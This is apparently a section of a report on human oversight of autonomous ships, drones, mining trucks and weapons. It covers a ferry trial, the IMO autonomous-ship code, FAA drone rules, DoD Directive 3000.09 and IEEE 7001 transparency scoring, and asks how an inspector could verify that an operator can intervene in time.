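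Finally, the team ran the system five times on *milliAmpere*, a research ferry in a sheltered harbour, with a diving flag as the hazard. A person triggered the alert by hand each time, so the trial did not test whether the ferry would notice the flag by itself. The model then chose a path, the ferry followed it, and an operator in the remote operations centre took control and docked it. The trial shows that the choice, the manoeuvre and the handover work together on a real vessel.

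The model took about 30 seconds to choose a path, longer than some operators need to take over. The system assumes the boat starts from rest. A boat moving at 5 knots would cover 77 metres in 30 seconds, so it would have to slow down or hold its position before choosing a path. Faster models answered in 6 or 7 seconds and were almost as good at scene understanding.

Operators in the trial wanted the screen to always show whether they or the automation had control. They preferred short text, and they wanted the hazard and the recommended path drawn on the camera picture so they did not have to look back and forth between it and a map.

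The boat relied on an internet connection to reach its models, which is the main obstacle to using it in remote settings. If it lost the connection, it would hold its position even if the fire was close. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing smaller models that can run on board. A vehicle out of contact would need such a model, as well as a manoeuvre that stays safe for much longer than a minute, since nobody may be able to take over for hours.

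## What do rules and standards require of oversight?

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted an international code for autonomous ships that calls for human oversight of every ship it covers. Semantic Lookout was designed to fit the draft of this code. Rules for drones, mines and weapons make comparable demands. But an operator can be formally in charge and still have no chance of preventing an accident. A good test of any such rule is whether an inspector could tell from evidence that the operator could intervene in time.

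### Which ships the IMO code covers

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if a crew is on board for other work. It also covers the remote operations centres that control these ships. The size threshold is 500 gross tonnage, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), but IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller ships where practicable. The code exempts warships and government ships on non-commercial service.

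The code would not have applied to Ran, and does not apply to passenger ferries like the one in the NTNU experiment. It is still useful to people who run such vehicles because it deals with problems they share, such as lost links and operators responsible for several vessels.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) wants autonomous ships to be as safe as conventional ones. To get a certificate, a company has to describe how the ship will operate, in what conditions it can do so safely and what it will do outside them. The company then assesses the risks and tests the ship. Simulations can be part of the tests but should not replace full-scale trials. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships, explains in *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* that operational limits, fallback arrangements and test evidence are therefore central to approval.

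### A master who may be ashore

Under the IMO's code, each ship has one human master at any time, who is responsible for its safe operation whether people or software are steering. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. The navigation system cannot use a voyage plan until the master has approved it. The master must also receive alerts at all times and have the means to intervene.

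In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Neves da Luz writes that the office of master remains but its location changes, and that the code does not settle civil or criminal liability. Naming a responsible person makes clear who should act, but does not show that this person can act in time.

A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that the authorities of the country where a ship is registered issue its certificate, so a centre with ships registered in three countries has to satisfy three authorities. The certificate's record lists the centre's communication equipment and how well it performs, including delay and bandwidth, which an inspector can measure.

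### Duties to understand, supervise and override

IMO expects crew and remote operators to be able to understand the system's output, supervise the system and check its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it if required. They must "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, and need "ample time and sufficient information" to do so, though the code gives no figure for ample time. The software must also let them take control "in a time frame that minimizes risk".

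The rules for the override are more specific. The override must be simple to use, work independently of the system it overrides and take effect immediately. Operators must also be able to see whether the link is working and who has control. Two locations must never have control at once.

In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, legal scholar Friedman (2026) sees a contradiction in the code, because it defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight. Friedman worked from a late draft, but the adopted text keeps both provisions. They are compatible if the operator supervises by exception.

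The requirement that someone always be able to take over a ship cannot be met while the ship is out of contact. IMO deals with this by requiring a reliable link that survives any single failure, and a fallback if the link becomes too poor. The ship must be able to enter its fallback and stay in it without creating an intolerable risk, and the company must be able to test this. Only the fallback requirement would make sense for a vehicle under ice, which is designed to operate without a link.

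### Several ships for one operator

The code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. A ship can have only one master at a time, but the code does not prohibit that person from being master of a second ship.

IMO asks for documents and procedures. Each ship needs its own statement of minimum staffing, and a centre with several ships needs a master plan for its watches, which every authority involved must approve. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing that approval. The company must also describe how people and software share tasks in normal operation and in emergencies, in enough detail for the authority to evaluate the operators' expected workload.

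The code requires alerts to be sorted by ship, and an operator must be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague at another workstation. In an emergency, "dedicated human operators, including the master," must be able to take control until it is over. This implies that someone else has to watch the other ships in the meantime, although the code does not explicitly require it. Arranging this is harder if the same master is also responsible for those ships.

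### What an inspector could find out

The table applies the inspector's question to the main provisions of the code.

| Provision | Possible evidence | Would it show that the operator could intervene in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Ample time to take over | Timed drills | Only if someone has worked out how much time is available |
| Immediate override | A test of the control | It shows that the control works, but not that the operator will use it in time |
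| Fallback after losing the link | Cutting the link during a trial | No, but it shows what happens when nobody can intervene |
| Staffing for several ships | Master plan, workload estimate | Only with drills in which several ships need help |
| Stored data | Records of real incidents | Yes, if they cover the operator as well as the ship |

In a drill based on the earlier example of a ship approaching ice, the operator orders the turn after 180 seconds and passes, because the limit is 282. If a second ship raises the same alert at the same moment and the operator deals with it after the first, the second order comes after 360 seconds, which is 78 seconds too late. The centre would therefore fail the drill with two ships, and its staffing documents alone would not show this.

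Records of real events are better evidence than drills, because operators do not know a real event is coming. The IMO requires enough data to reconstruct a ship's operations completely, including automated decisions and, where applicable, remote operation. Remote operations centres must keep the information they send, receive and use in tamper-proof storage. An investigator could then compare the time an alert reached the screen with the time the operator took control.

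The minimum storage period is 30 days. If a centre kept its data no longer than that, an annual inspection could examine only the last month, about 8 per cent of the year, and the data on any earlier unreported near miss would already be gone.

IMO's work on conventional ships may also lead to better alarms. DNV reports that the same committee endorsed a plan for standards to stop alarms from overwhelming engine control rooms, with completion due by 2028.

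### The timetable to a binding code

Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments are to try out the voluntary code during an "experience-building phase". IMO plans to develop the binding version in 2028, and expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

These dates may slip. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), several delegations called 2032 unrealistic and suggested 2036. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to revisit the date. It also ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work and postponed that discussion to its December 2026 session.

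That decision will affect how much anyone learns about oversight. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea asked for standardised data collection. If the forms cover only whether operators found the code practical, IMO will learn little about takeovers. It could instead collect the number of ships per operator and the time required and available for each takeover. DNV notes that IMO may adopt the binding code before this phase is complete, so IMO needs the most useful data early.

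### One pilot, one drone

Unlike the ship code, US rules for small drones set a numerical limit on how many one person can pilot. Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations allows only one at a time without a waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the pilot or a chain of observers must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight unless they have a waiver.

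An inspector can check both limits by counting the drones and seeing whether they are in view. Meeting the limits does not prove that a pilot will react in time, and having only one aircraft to watch did not prevent the Watchkeeper accident. But keeping the drone in sight lets the pilot watch it without delay and without relying on its sensors, which operators of distant vehicles usually cannot do.

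The same limits make drones less useful in a disaster, where the search area may stretch for dozens of miles. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore wants to allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight under new rules called Part 108. It published a proposal on 7 August 2025 and later reopened it for comment, according to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reports that the agency sent the final version to the government's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making its contents public.

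Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, with a deadline approaching that month. Until a final rule takes effect, companies still need waivers for such flights. The proposal would make the operating company mainly responsible and replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor and flight coordinators. If the final rule does the same, inspectors will no longer be able to judge supervision by counting drones and will need other evidence.

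### Stopping a truck and stopping a weapon

Mines in Western Australia run large fleets of driverless haul trucks. The state's 2015 code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia*, takes a risk-based approach in which each mine has to identify the hazards of its own system and show how it controls them.

If a truck can safely stop, an inspector can easily test whether an intervention would work. The inspector can have someone press the remote stop while the truck is moving at 40 kilometres an hour and measure how far it travels before stopping. If the command takes 2 seconds to arrive, the truck covers 22 metres before it begins to brake. The inspector can then cut the radio link and check that the truck stops by itself. These tests don't show whether a controller watching many trucks would notice that an intervention was needed.

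US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon malfunctions.

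This definition is close to the inspector's question because it compares the time an operator needs with the time until serious harm. But it does not define how much damage is unacceptable, and outsiders are unlikely to see the test results. Jamming can also prevent an operator from stopping anything.

The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or else end it or request further instructions. This requirement is easier to check because a record of the weapon's position and actions can show whether it kept to limits such as 20 minutes within a particular square on the map. The limits still work without a communications link, provided the weapon can determine its position. They restrict where and when the weapon can do harm, but give the operator no way to correct a mistake inside the permitted area.

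### Scoring an underwater vehicle with IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, provides a way to measure transparency. Because different people need different information, a system receives a separate score for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, certification bodies, accident investigators, and experts who advise in legal proceedings. Scores range from 0 for no transparency to 5 for the most. Designers can use them to specify a new system or assess an existing one.

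Alan Winfield, who led the work on the standard, and colleagues described the levels for users in a 2021 paper on the draft. The table applies them to a hypothetical underwater survey vehicle with a chat interface like MIRIAM.

| Level | What the user receives | Does the vehicle provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written information on how the system works and behaves | Yes, in a manual |
| 2 | Interactive material for learning how it behaves | Yes, in a mission simulator |
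| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it has just done | Yes, through the chat |
| 4 | An answer, on request, about what it would do in a given situation | No |
| 5 | A continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs | No |

The vehicle scores 3 for users. Level 4 would require it to answer questions such as what it would do if its sonar failed 5 kilometres under the ice. This may be the most valuable level for a vehicle that will lose contact, because the crew can ask before the dive and change the plan if they don't like the answer. Level 5 would be of little use without a communications link.

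Once the vehicle is out of acoustic range, the crew cannot query it. They still have the manual and the simulator, but they can no longer get the explanations that earned the vehicle level 3. A single score therefore does not show the large difference between the start of a dive and the rest of it. Scoring the vehicle twice, with and without contact, would be more informative.

For investigators, the score depends on what the vehicle records. Suppose it stores timestamped sensor readings, commands and changes of behaviour, but not the reasons for its decisions. An investigator could establish that it turned back at 14:32 but would have to infer why. The vehicle would earn a middling score, because the fullest records also include reasons.

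Even good records are useless if they stay under the ice, as Ran's did. The IMO requires ships to protect their stored data during an accident and to have a way to retrieve it afterwards. An underwater vehicle could partly meet this aim by sending its latest records before it loses contact.

An inspector cannot judge from a high score alone whether anyone can intervene, and also needs to know when the operator received a warning, responded and gained control.

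### Broad goals and measurable limits

Regulators have good reasons for not fixing a takeover time. IMO wants its code to be technology-neutral and to avoid unintended barriers to new technologies. Ships also differ too much for one number to suit them all. A limit of 60 seconds would be far too long for a ferry with another boat 20 seconds away, and needlessly strict for a cargo ship with half an hour of open water ahead. If IMO put a poor number in a binding code, governments would have to negotiate again to change it.

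There is also little experience to draw on, since few fully uncrewed ships are in service and most evidence on takeovers comes from simulators and small trials. Delegations told IMO that the experience-building phase should supply evidence for the binding code without becoming too burdensome, and asked it to consider the limited capacity of developing maritime nations.

The argument for measurable limits is that nobody can clearly fail a requirement for "ample time". One authority might approve three ships per operator and another ten, and both could say they had followed the code. After an accident, the company could argue that its operator had enough time, and the investigator would have no agreed figure to check that claim against. Companies also have little reason to volunteer unflattering numbers, as the robotaxi inquiry showed.

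Performance figures can also be misleading. A centre that knows when a drill is coming can put its best operator on duty, and a centre that has to meet a time limit may teach operators to press the override before they understand the situation. Passing a few drills is also weak evidence of reliability, since an operator who succeeds in 20 out of 20 could still have a true failure rate of about one in seven.

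A regulator can require measurement without setting the same limit for every company. IMO already lets each company agree its evaluation criteria with the authority that approves the ship. The authority could make the company state how long an operator will need to take over, how many ships each operator will supervise, and how much time the ship's sensors and fallback will provide. If the company declared three minutes for an operator supervising two ships, an inspector could arrive near the end of a night watch, trigger an alert on both ships and time the response.
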